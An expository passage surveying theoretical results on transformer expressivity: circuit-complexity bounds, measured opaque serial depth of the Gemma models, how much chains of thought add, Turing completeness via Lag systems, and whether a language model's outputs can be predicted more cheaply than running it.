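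The bound depends on the type of attention and the precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare softmax with two simplified kinds of attention. In unique hard attention, each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. In average-hard attention, it averages over all positions tied for the highest score. Transformers with unique hard attention stay within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Those with softmax or average-hard attention also stay within AC0 if the precision is a fixed number of bits, regardless of input length. With logarithmic precision, they need threshold gates to compute averages, and the bound becomes TC0. Limits that come from AC0 don't depend on a conjecture, because AC0 circuits have been proven unable to compute majority.

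Real models use softmax with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32 for each number, so strictly speaking they belong to the weaker group. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows, for example, that a threshold circuit can recognise any string of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, but a fixed-precision encoder (a transformer in which every position can use information from every other) can't. The encoder fails only when the input is long compared with its precision. For an input of n = 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17, which is close to the number of bits in use, so logarithmic precision reasonably describes models at the input lengths people use.

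Rounding rules matter too. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, give the example of adding 1, 4 and 5 in a format with three significant binary digits. Adding from left to right gives 10. Adding 4 and 5 first gives 9, which doesn't fit and rounds to 8, and adding 1 then gives 9 again, which rounds to 8. Chiang warns that different rounding conventions seem to give transformers different powers, but all the variants he compares are within TC0.

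According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers with average-hard attention can solve every problem in TC0 if the prompt may include blank padding tokens, so for them the bound is exact. Padding gives the model more positions to compute with in parallel, but no additional serial steps.

### The depth of a real model

Strictly speaking, these theorems don't rule out any computation for a particular model. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights, accepts up to 128,000 tokens. It therefore computes a finite function, and every finite function is in TC0 because a large enough table can hold all its values. The circuit in the proof would also be absurdly large for this model. Each position's vector has 5,376 entries, or 86,016 bits at 16 bits per entry, so a lookup table for a single vector would need 2⁸⁶⁰¹⁶ AND gates. The theorems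 describe what a fixed design can compute as inputs get longer. Finding the limits of one model at one input length requires counting its operations.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026), estimates the opaque serial depth of the Gemma 3 models. This is the serial depth a model can use between one readable output and the next. The paper treats everything the model does as one large circuit and marks the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens. For each marked point, it takes the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes that point from earlier marked points. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these values. In a standard transformer, every token is a marked point, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

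Their circuits work on numbers instead of bits. Adding or multiplying two numbers, taking the larger or smaller of them, or applying a simple function to one number counts as one step. Summing n numbers by adding pairs in parallel takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. This is why the depth they report grows slightly with prompt length, whereas the depth of a threshold circuit stays constant.

They illustrate the method with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and replaces a negative sum with zero (one step). The output unit multiplies and adds in three steps. The total is 2 + 4 +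 3 = 9 steps.

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. Ten can attend to the whole prompt, and the other 52 attend only to a window of recent tokens. At 128,000 tokens, each of the ten has a depth of 199: 89 for attention, 32 for the feed-forward network, 76 for four steps that rescale the vectors, and 2 for adding the results back in. Each of the 52 has a depth of 185. The layers contribute 1,990 + 9,620 = 11,610, and steps at the beginning and end of the pass add 52, for a total of 11,662. Doubling the prompt length adds only 20 to this total. The table gives the totals for the Gemma 3 family at each model's longest input, which is 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

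| Model | Layers | Upper bound, by hand | Upper bound, by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

All these figures are upper bounds. The definition refers to the shallowest possible circuit, which is probably infeasible to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the circuit that the model's own operations form, though a shallower one could exist. Their automatic program gives figures 27 to 29 per cent higher than counting by hand, because it misses simplifications such as including a constant term in a sum instead of adding it afterwards. The count also includes routine arithmetic, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model can carry out 11,662 steps of reasoning before it writes a token.

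Models can be compared safely only when they are measured by the same method. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the program on the newer Gemma 4 models at about 256,000 tokens. It gave 13,750 for the 31B model, less than for Gemma 3 27B, and 21,235 for 26B A4B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, are probably shallower than others. Judging by its name, 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion weights active for each token, yet it is the deepest of the four Gemma 4 models measured. The earlier suggestion rested on comparing one 28-layer test model, given a 512-token input, with a 48-layer model at its full input length. Those differences in layers and input length could account for much of the difference in depth.

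Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a variant of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They find that depth in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current models, including its flagship Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Models that feed their internal vectors back into themselves without turning them into tokens could be far deeper.

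One objection to any measure of depth is that a table of all possible inputs and outputs is always shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by allowing only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. But for any single model, some polynomial is large enough to allow the table. Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, has about 10⁵⁴² possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the table would need an entry for each. A polynomial limit of the number of weights raised to the 52nd power exceeds that number. Sheffield and colleagues avoid the problem by capping the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. The table would be no use to a forecaster anyway, because filling it in would require running the model on every prompt.

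### Why a shallow computation can still be expensive

A forward pass takes a fixed amount of computation that is known in advance, which is the most useful fact about it for someone who wants to predict a model. Most of that computation is multiplying vectors by matrices of weights, and each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Gemma 3 27B therefore needs about 54 billion operations per token, or 54 trillion for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, plus the comparisons in attention. A pass always finishes, so the halting problem sets no limit on predicting it.

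With 1,000 tokens, the serial depth of that pass is at most about 11,500 steps, so on average nearly 5 billion operations can take place at each step. A forecaster would therefore save little by shortening the serial depth and could save much more by reducing the total number of operations. But a shallow computation doesn't necessarily have a shortcut that reduces that total.

A counting argument like one Claude Shannon used in 1949 shows why. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, because each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs can have either answer. A description of a circuit with 20,000 two-input gates only has to specify which of 16 operations each gate performs and where its two inputs come from. That takes about 33 bits per gate, or 660,000 bits in all, so these circuits can compute at most 2⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ different functions. Nearly all yes-or-no functions of 20 bits therefore need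 more than 20,000 gates, even though the lookup table described above can compute any of them with a circuit of depth three.

The argument shows that some shallow functions take a lot of computation, but not that a trained model computes one of them. Trained weights have a lot of structure, which might allow a method that gives exactly the same probabilities with less computation. Proving that a particular function has no small circuit is very hard, and none of the results about TC0 prove this for a language model. A pass may therefore be irreducible in total work, but nobody has shown that it is.

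Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, and the small model will often choose the same token with far less computation. Sheffield and colleagues don't count a distilled model as a representation of the original, because it may match the original's test scores and still behave differently. That rule is right for measuring depth, but a distilled model may be enough for a forecaster who only wants the most likely token. If it isn't accurate enough, the forecaster can still run one pass of the original, which takes a known amount of computation.

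## What does writing intermediate tokens add?

The limits on a forward pass hold for each token a model writes, but not for the text as a whole, because the model can write down a result and start again at the first layer with that result in its input. Theorists study this loop by treating the model as a function f that takes a string and returns the next token. They write fᵏ(x) for the prompt x followed by the first k tokens the model generates. So f⁰(x) = x, and each step adds one token: fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)), where the dot joins two strings.

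Merrill and Sabharwal sort problems by how many intermediate tokens a transformer needs to write to solve them. CoT(t) is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide by writing on the order of t intermediate tokens, where t may depend on the input length n. Constant factors don't count, so 5n tokens are equivalent to n. The number of layers is fixed, but the numerical precision may grow with the logarithm of n + t.

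Their main result compares CoT(t) with TIME(t), the problems a Turing machine can solve in on the order of t steps. Leaving out powers of logarithms,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. So t tokens are enough to do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, and a Turing machine can reproduce t tokens of a transformer's output in about t² + n² steps. The squares come from attention. To imitate the model, the machine keeps a list of the key and value vectors for every position and goes through the list again for each new token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 10,000, that is at most 11,000 passes over 11,000 positions, or 121 million comparisons.

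Memory is also bounded. A machine that stores only the tokens and recomputes everything else for each pass needs memory on the order of t + log n, but takes much more time.

### How the power grows with the length of the chain

A chain whose length grows only with log n adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal's memory bound shows that a model with such a chain can solve only problems solvable in logarithmic memory, which probably excludes directed graph connectivity and all P-complete problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for models that compute with numbers without an exponent. With a chain this short, these models stay within TC0, the same class as a single pass.

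The argument is that a circuit can try every possible chain at once. Suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and then writes ten, each 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 possible chains. The circuit has a separate part for each chain, which checks whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. This reduces serial depth but requires much more computation overall. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens instead of two, ten tokens allow about 10⁵⁴ chains, so the theorem offers no practical way to predict even a very short chain.

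With a chain of about n tokens, a model can simulate any finite automaton on an input of n symbols. It writes one token per symbol to record the automaton's new state, which it computes from only the previous state and the next symbol. Li and colleagues give the example of tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. This problem is NC1-complete, so a single pass cannot solve it at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Chains of linear length can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in at most about n² steps.

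A transformer that writes about n² tokens can solve directed graph connectivity, the problem of the one-way roads, by following the roads systematically. Transformers that can write any polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. This follows from the two bounds, since the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. P includes Horn-clause satisfiability and the prediction of Rule 110, so transformers with chains of this length can solve problems that a single pass almost certainly can't. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. Writing n² tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens already takes a million passes.

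### Recording a Turing machine in text

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the first half of their bound by constructing a transformer that writes one token for each step of a Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The tape never appears in the text, so the transformer has to compute the current cell's contents from these tokens.

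Suppose a machine starts in cell 0 of a blank tape. It writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, writes C and moves left, then writes D and moves left. The moves add up to zero, so the head is back in cell 0. Only the first step wrote there, so the machine now reads A. If it leaves the A in place and moves right, it reaches cell 1, where it wrote B and then D. The model must retrieve D because it is the more recent symbol.

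Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise the method in three steps: add up the moves to find the head's position, find the latest earlier step at that position, and read off the symbol written then. The first step is awkward for a transformer because attention computes averages instead of sums. A head in cell 3 is represented as 3/12 at the 12th position in the text but as 3/7 at the seventh, and the model has to map both numbers to the same cell.

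Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. It uses layer normalisation, a step already present in transformers that rescales vectors to a standard length. For head position h and text position i, the model forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and normalises it. Dividing all four entries by i doesn't change their proportions, so the normalised vector depends only on h. For cell 3, both 3/12 and 3/7 lead to (0.671, 0.224, −0.671, −0.224). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 otherwise, so attention gives its highest score to earlier visits to the current cell. A second term in the score favours later steps, which breaks the tie between B and D.

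This construction relies on average-hard attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Softmax always gives some weight to lower scores, and the scores can be very close. For cells 3 and 4, the dot product is 0.997. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, it differs from 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. The construction also needs a slightly more flexible form of layer normalisation than real models have, and a rule that stops each position from attending to itself.

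In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid these close scores by storing positions in binary. Their transformers use softmax and still need only on the order of one token per machine step. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the model's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the longest run it must handle. Going from a million steps to a billion raises that logarithm from 20 to 30, so the model needs to be about 50% deeper.

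Li and colleagues' construction simulates a circuit instead of a Turing machine. A model can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, each of which records the output of one gate. The vector that encodes a token's position also specifies the next gate's type and its two inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, and the feed-forward network computes the gate. Because the position vectors contain the circuit, this method may need a different model for each input length. The extra serial depth comes from feeding each written token back in as input. Once the model has written down a value that took many layers to compute, the next pass can use it from the first layer.

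### Rule 110, one cell per token

A row of eight cells under Rule 110 makes the difference between writing and not writing concrete. The cells beyond both edges are always 0, and the prompt is the starting row 00000001. A model that writes out the next four rows produces

00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111

which is 32 tokens if each cell is a token. The three old cells that determine a new one are the tokens nine, eight and seven places before it. (At the edges, a fixed 0 takes the place of one of them.) For example, the 31st token is the seventh cell of the last row. The three tokens it depends on are the last three cells of the row above, 1, 0 and 1. The middle cell is 0 and the cell to its right is 1, so the new token is 1.

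Each pass therefore needs only three attention heads to fetch the three values and a feed-forward network to apply a table with eight entries. The work per token stays about the same however many rows the model has already written. The model writes the 32 tokens one at a time, but they make up only four stages that have to happen in order, because the cells within a row don't depend on one another.

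A model that has to give the last row's seventh cell immediately can't write out the three rows in between, so it has to do the equivalent work inside one pass. This is possible for four rows because the last position can attend to all eight starting cells and hold them in its vector, and the feed-forward network in each layer can turn one row into the next. A model with 62 layers could compute about 60 rows this way. To reach row 1,000, it would have to advance about 17 rows per layer or find some other shortcut.

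With only eight cells, such a shortcut exists, because a table with one entry for each of the 256 possible rows can give row 1,000 directly. For wider rows, the table soon becomes too large to store. To find one cell after 1,000 steps without interference from the edges, a model needs 2,001 starting cells. If it writes only the later cells that can affect the answer, the chain is exactly a million tokens long. No fixed number of layers can replace such chains for every starting row and every number of steps unless TC0 equals P.

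The content of the tokens matters, as well as their number. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers prompted a model to write a string of dots as long as the reasoning the problem needed. The model did no better than when it answered immediately. If the Rule 110 model wrote thirty-two dots, it would have no row of cells to read back.

### Whether longer chains always add power

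Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds allow chains of n and n² tokens to solve the same problems, because a Turing machine can reproduce a chain of n tokens in about n² steps, and a chain of n² tokens can reproduce n² steps of a Turing machine. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that the longer chain can solve more. For any ordinary function r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above 0, the problems solvable with about r(n) tokens are a strict subset of those solvable with about r(n)¹⁺ᵋ. For example, some problem can be solved with about n¹·¹ tokens, but no choice of transformer weights solves it with about n.

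The proof of the time hierarchy theorem doesn't carry over easily because, as Le and colleagues point out, it isn't clear what it would mean for one transformer to take another as input and simulate it. They start instead from the known translations between transformers and Turing machines:

CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊆ CoT(r³) ⊆ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹).

The time hierarchy theorem separates TIME(r³) from TIME(r⁹), so CoT(r) and CoT(r⁹) must differ. These exponents are larger than necessary, since the sharper bound with r² would separate CoT(r) from CoT(r²·¹). But neither bound separates CoT(n) from CoT(n²).

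A technique called padding closes the gap. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that n tokens could solve everything n² tokens can. A problem that needs n³ tokens needs a million for an input of 100 tokens. Adding 1,000 asterisks to the end of the input makes it 1,100 tokens long without making the problem harder. The million tokens are now within the quadratic limit, since 1,100² is 1,210,000. By the assumption, some other transformer can then solve the padded problem with a linear number of tokens, or about 1,100.

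The original input has no asterisks, but a transformer can write them at the start of its chain. It writes 1,000 asterisks and then runs the faster model on the result, using about 2,100 tokens in total, well under 100², or 10,000. So if n tokens could solve every problem that n² tokens can, then n² tokens could solve every problem that n³ tokens can, and therefore n tokens could too. Repeating the argument gives n⁵ and then n⁹, which contradicts the separation already proved. For ε = 0.01, the same argument takes ten rounds instead of three.

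Most of the paper's technical work goes into making this possible with attention. The model for the padded problem has to ignore the asterisks, which would otherwise change its averages. The model that writes the asterisks has to stop at the right place and then behave as if they had been in the prompt.

The theorem doesn't identify a practical problem that needs the longer chain. Its proof doesn't cover chains shorter than the input, and Le and colleagues leave open whether a chain longer by only a power of a logarithm adds anything. Like the other results, the theorem compares growth rates, so it can't show that a particular model would gain from writing 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000. It does show that there is no length beyond which longer chains stop adding power, and that better training couldn't shorten every chain of n¹·¹ tokens to about n.

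### Universal computation by decoding

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine for as long as it runs if the chain of thought has no length limit. Older proofs used hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves it for softmax attention by simulating a counter machine, which stores a few whole numbers and can only change them by fixed amounts and test whether they are zero. Softmax attention is better suited to counting than to finding one exact tape cell. However, according to Brösamle and Eckstein, this simulation needs a number of tokens that grows exponentially with the Turing machine's running time.

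These results concern models that pick each token by a fixed rule. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) extended them to models that sample. They showed that, once the intermediate tokens are removed from the output, models with unlimited precision can represent the same probability distributions over the remaining strings as Turing machines that choose their steps at random. The probability of a final string is the sum of the probabilities of all the different chains that end in it.

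These proofs all show that suitable weights exist. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, tested a specific model, Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. They used a Lag system, a simple computer that stores a string. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds one or two new symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. One Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine. By automated trial and error, the researchers found a system prompt (an instruction placed before every input) that made Llama-4 apply every rule correctly at temperature zero. A run of any length uses only these rules, so checking all 1,857 is enough to prove that the whole process is universal.

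They then did the same with models whose random weights were never trained. Instead of using a system prompt, they trained one small network to translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the model and another to translate the outputs back. This worked for both transformers and recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, once the models were above a certain size, which depended on the design. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training doesn't create the ability to compute universally but makes the model more "programmable", so people can get the computation they want by describing it in ordinary language.

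The experiment shows that universality requires little of the language model itself. The model only has to act as a table with 1,857 entries, and an ordinary lookup table could replace it. A program around the model keeps the growing string, moves along it and calls the model again. With random weights, some of the learning also takes place in the two translators. Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when language models fail at planning or logic, the cause is the prompt and not a built-in limit on what models can compute, though they acknowledge that complexity limits what people can get from a model in practice. Their inference may be true if time and memory are unlimited, but a suitable prompt could still require far more steps than anyone could run.

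Without that surrounding program, a real model is a finite machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a model's context window, the longest text it can process, has a fixed size, such as 256,000 tokens. About 10⁶⁹³⁵⁷³ different texts could fill Gemma 3 27B's window. Because that number is finite, a model that always takes the most probable token and sees only its window must eventually stop or repeat itself, so the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't apply to it. This argument no longer holds if the model can read and write files of unlimited size.

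A model can also make better use of a limited window by summarising. In the method Brösamle and Eckstein study, the model writes some reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues with only the summary in view. The window then only has to fit the memory the computation uses, rather than every step it has taken. For Rule 110 on eight cells, the latest row is a complete summary, so a small window is enough for any number of rows.

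### What trained models learn to do

As with the constructions for a single pass, training may not find the weights that these proofs use. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this caveat applies only to their lower bound. There may be problems within that bound that no model learns to solve. The upper bound holds regardless of training, so no transformer with a chain of that length can solve a problem outside it.

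Jiang and colleagues partly address this with a theorem about learning. It concerns an idealised procedure that takes all inputs up to a given length and picks a model that produces the right chain for each, favouring simpler models. If that length limit is large enough, the chosen model is right for inputs of every length. But the theorem doesn't specify in advance how large the limit must be, and developers train models by gradually adjusting their weights, which may not find the model the procedure would pick.

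Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks they expected to be serial. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write the intermediate results first. A third group had to predict the intermediate results during training but couldn't read them back. This tested whether chains help only because they provide more training data. On the task with five objects, models that couldn't use a chain mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing, while models with a chain did well. To score the chains, the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens and checked whether the model predicted every next one, instead of letting it write the whole chain itself.

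Another of their tasks, repeated squaring, shows why failure without a chain is weak evidence that a problem needs one. If you start from 2 and keep only the remainder after division by 997, four squarings give 4, 16, 256 and 731. The models struggled to learn this without a chain, but a single layer was enough with one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't quite meet the conditions under which theorists believe the problem is serial. It has a shortcut, but the models without a chain didn't learn it or anything like it. Because 997 is prime, 2⁹⁹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, and someone who knows this can shrink the exponent first and find the result of 1,000 squarings with about 30 multiplications.

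Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search that tries a number, follows its consequences and backtracks when that number fails. Models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably. Models of the same size that kept the whole chain in context failed once the chain grew past a certain length. Making the models larger helped with longer chains, as their theory predicts, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had almost no effect. They caution that even their more realistic theory overestimates what models learn, since transformers are hard to train on finite automata, the theory's simplest case.

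## Where does irreducibility enter when the thing predicted is a language model?

Two published theorems together imply that some transformers, when they write a chain of thought, can't be predicted with little computation. Neither theorem is about prediction, but the conclusion follows from them in three steps. Let t be a time limit that depends on the prompt's length n, such as n³, and let ε be any small number above 0.

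1. Turing machines can solve some yes-or-no problem within about t steps, but none can solve it within t¹⁻ᵋ steps. This is the time hierarchy theorem, which Le and colleagues state for machines with several tapes.
2. Some transformer solves the same problem by writing about t intermediate tokens before its answer. This follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of Turing machines, which they prove for any t that is at most a polynomial in n.
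3. No algorithm can therefore predict that transformer's final answer within t¹⁻ᵋ steps for every prompt. The transformer's answer is always the correct solution, so an algorithm that predicted it would also solve the problem, and would do so faster than step 1 allows.

If t is n³ and ε is 0.01, for example, no algorithm can always give the answer within n²·⁹⁷ steps.

Such a transformer could imitate the machine in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, which simulates a program on the program's own description and gives the opposite answer. If someone claims to have a fast predictor for this transformer, a sceptic can prompt the transformer with the predictor's program. The transformer then simulates the predictor in its chain of thought and gives the opposite of the predicted answer. This doesn't work against a slow predictor, because the transformer reaches its token limit before the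 simulation finishes.

This argument doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the limits on a single pass, which assume that TC0 differs from larger classes. It restricts only the predictor's running time, so it applies even to a program written specially for this transformer after years of studying its weights. Every fast predictor is wrong on infinitely many prompts. If one were wrong on only finitely many, adding a table of corrections for those prompts would produce a fast predictor that is never wrong, which cannot exist.

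The number of steps a computation takes depends on the machine, so *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* defines irreducibility relative to a model of computation. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a symbol, while an ordinary computer can jump to any place in its memory. Merrill and Sabharwal mention a search method that takes about n steps with jumps and about n² without them. If a predictor can use jumps, the derivation guarantees only that it needs at least about the square root of t steps. A hierarchy theorem for machines with jumps, together with a transformer that simulates them one step per token, would remove this square-root loss.

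### The gap between predicting and running

Even on a Turing machine, the derivation doesn't show that running the transformer is the fastest way to predict it. Because of attention, Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation takes about t² + n² steps to reproduce a chain of t tokens from an input of length n, or about a trillion steps for a million tokens. The derivation only rules out predictors that take substantially fewer than a million steps, so it allows one that is a million times faster than running the model.

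For the transformer in the derivation, the Turing machine it imitates is such a predictor, because it gives the same answer in about t steps. Anyone who knows how the transformer was built can run that machine instead. The problem the transformer solves has no shortcut, but the transformer is an inefficient way of solving it. Getting the answer therefore takes about as many steps as the model writes tokens, which is much less computation than the model itself uses.

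The difference is larger for a real model, because each token requires a full pass through the weights. If Gemma 3 27B wrote out a million cells of Rule 110, it would use about 54 billion operations per cell, or 5.4 × 10¹⁶ in all. A short program could produce the same cells with a million look-ups in a table of eight entries. Most of this reduction is a constant factor, which doesn't affect whether a computation is irreducible, but a forecaster who recognises the task would still take advantage of it.

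Le and colleagues leave open whether the quadratic time is ever necessary. They ask whether a Turing machine can always solve a problem in only slightly more than r steps when a transformer solves it with r tokens. If so, every such transformer has a predictor that avoids nearly all the computation attention requires. Otherwise, some transformers are harder to predict than the length of their output suggests.

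The derivation also doesn't restrict how the predictor reaches its answer, whereas irreducibility as defined in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* requires the predictor to go through the earlier states. A predictor might take about t steps without computing anything that resembles the transformer's intermediate tokens.

### Prediction with many processors

A similar argument applies to serial depth, assuming that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution. Some transformer solves such a problem by writing a polynomial number of tokens. A fast parallel method that could predict its answer for every prompt would also solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

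The assumption gives a more natural example. The time hierarchy theorem provides a problem constructed only so that fast machines can't solve it, whereas the P-complete problems include predicting Rule 110 and Horn-clause satisfiability, which resembles ordinary reasoning from rules. A model that works through a long set of "if A and B, then C" rules could be doing something that no fast parallel method can reproduce in every case.

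A forecaster might train a second network to give the first one's answer in a single pass. Liu and colleagues relate their work to the hypothesis that any parallelisable model, whatever its design, must fail on inherently serial problems. The second network is such a model, so on this hypothesis it must be wrong for some prompts. Adding processors also gives only a limited speed-up, because they can't shorten the serial part of a job. Liu and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, which describes this limit. If a twentieth of the work must be done in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than 20 times faster.

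Neither argument applies to a single forward pass. Without intermediate tokens, the arguments have no Turing machine simulation to build on, and a pass is already a fast parallel computation. Some of the computation in a pass may be impossible to compress, but no theorem shows that it is.

The universal Lag system that Lewandowski and colleagues ran on Llama-4 shows the difference between predicting one response and predicting a long run. The system has 249 symbols, which make 62,001 possible pairs, but only 1,857 pairs have a rule. Of these rules, 1,843 add one symbol to the string and 14 add two. Anyone with the table of rules can tell what the prompted model will write in response to any pair the system can produce, without running the model. They still have no general shortcut for finding the string after a billion steps, because the system can simulate any Turing machine. The irreducibility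 that theorists can prove therefore comes from the loop rather than from the individual responses.

### From the theorem to a deployed model

The transformer in the derivation got its weights differently from a commercial model, and the theorem covers every prompt, a specific final answer and inputs of unlimited length. Each of these points weakens the conclusion in a different way.

People have prompted trained language models to simulate a Turing machine, though no developer chose the models' weights for that purpose. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found a single system prompt that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system with 262 symbols.

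Lag systems are slow because the string works like a queue, and the system can only return to a symbol it has just passed by moving all the others from the front to the back. With 10,000 symbols, that takes about 10,000 calls to the model. The Llama-4 version also needs the 14 rules that write two symbols, because they let the string grow. Schuurmans and colleagues explain that a system writing only one symbol at a time would be a weaker kind of machine, whose memory never exceeds the length of its input.

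Step 2 of the derivation therefore holds for at least two trained models. But each step of the Turing machine takes many more calls to the model, so the limit on predictors is weaker. The experiments show that a user can make a trained model carry out an irreducible computation. They give no evidence about how often models do this when someone asks for a recipe or a proof.

The theorem also implies only that a fast predictor must fail on some prompts. The prompt used in the proof is a description of the predictor, which no customer is likely to type. A more ordinary candidate is a request to apply SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, 500 times to a short text and say whether the result is even. Nobody knows how to get the answer without doing most of the scrambling, although nobody has proved it impossible. (A forecaster could still run a normal program for this and get the answer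 long before the model did.) If such requests are rare, a fast predictor may be right nearly all the time, but it can't be guaranteed right on every prompt.

Predicting something coarser than the exact output doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the derivation already concerns a single yes-or-no answer, which is as coarse as an output can be. Whether a coarse property is easier to predict depends on how it is connected to the hard part of the computation. For the constructed transformer, it is trivial to predict that each intermediate token will record one step of a machine and that the answer will be yes or no, and the only hard part is predicting which answer it will be.

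The same is true of a property such as refusal. A user could tell a model to refuse a request if a certain cell of Rule 110 is 1 after 1,000 steps and to comply otherwise. If the model follows the instruction, predicting whether it will refuse is as hard as finding the cell's value. With most prompts, a refusal presumably depends on the topic and the wording, which a forecaster can check without following a long computation. Tabatabaei Ghomi's point that irreducible systems often allow imperfect or coarse predictions therefore applies to many properties of a model's output, but not to every property with a simple description.

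The last difference is the hardest to overcome. The theorem describes what happens as prompts and chains grow without limit, but a deployed model has a fixed context window. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore rules out nothing for any one model, and the same is true of the limits on a single pass.

At the lengths that reasoning models write, the derivation can exclude a drastic shortcut for some transformer, but not a modest one. Suppose that the transformer needs 10 log₂ t tokens to simulate one step of a rival predictor. To contradict a predictor that takes t⁰·⁹ steps, it then needs 10 t⁰·⁹ log₂ t tokens, which is less than t only if t is above about 10³⁰. It can contradict a predictor that takes only √t steps once t reaches about 21,000, provided that the prompt has room for the predictor's program.

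Cryptographers are in a similar position. They rely on the absence of shortcuts for functions with a fixed input length, and their evidence is that many people have looked for one and failed. One could reasonably believe on similar evidence that a particular long computation by a language model has no large shortcut, but the theorem would not prove it.

When a program stores text outside the model's context window, the total length of the text is limited only by storage, which brings the theory closer to practice. With unlimited storage and time, some questions about the output become undecidable.

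### Wolfram on training and irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argues in his 2023 essay *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* that learning compresses data by using regularities, and that an irreducible process has few of them. He concludes that the more a system makes "true use" of its computational capabilities, the more irreducible its behaviour will be and the harder it will be to train.

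He thinks the situation is more extreme for ChatGPT because the network that produces each token has no loops. Its longest path has about 400 layers, and it uses each neuron only once per token. But he also points out an "outer loop" in which ChatGPT reads the tokens it has already written, and every turn of this loop is visible in the text. He expected ChatGPT to be able to follow shallow rules of the form "this goes to that", but to fail when given rules for a deep computation with many potentially irreducible steps. For such computations, he recommended that it use ordinary computational tools.

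Wolfram is less definite about the forward pass than these remarks suggest. He says a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may be computationally irreducible, in which case the only way to find out what it does is to trace each step. Or scientists may just not have discovered the laws that would summarise it. He raises the same doubt about language models, though he hopes the richness of language will help people get further in understanding them.

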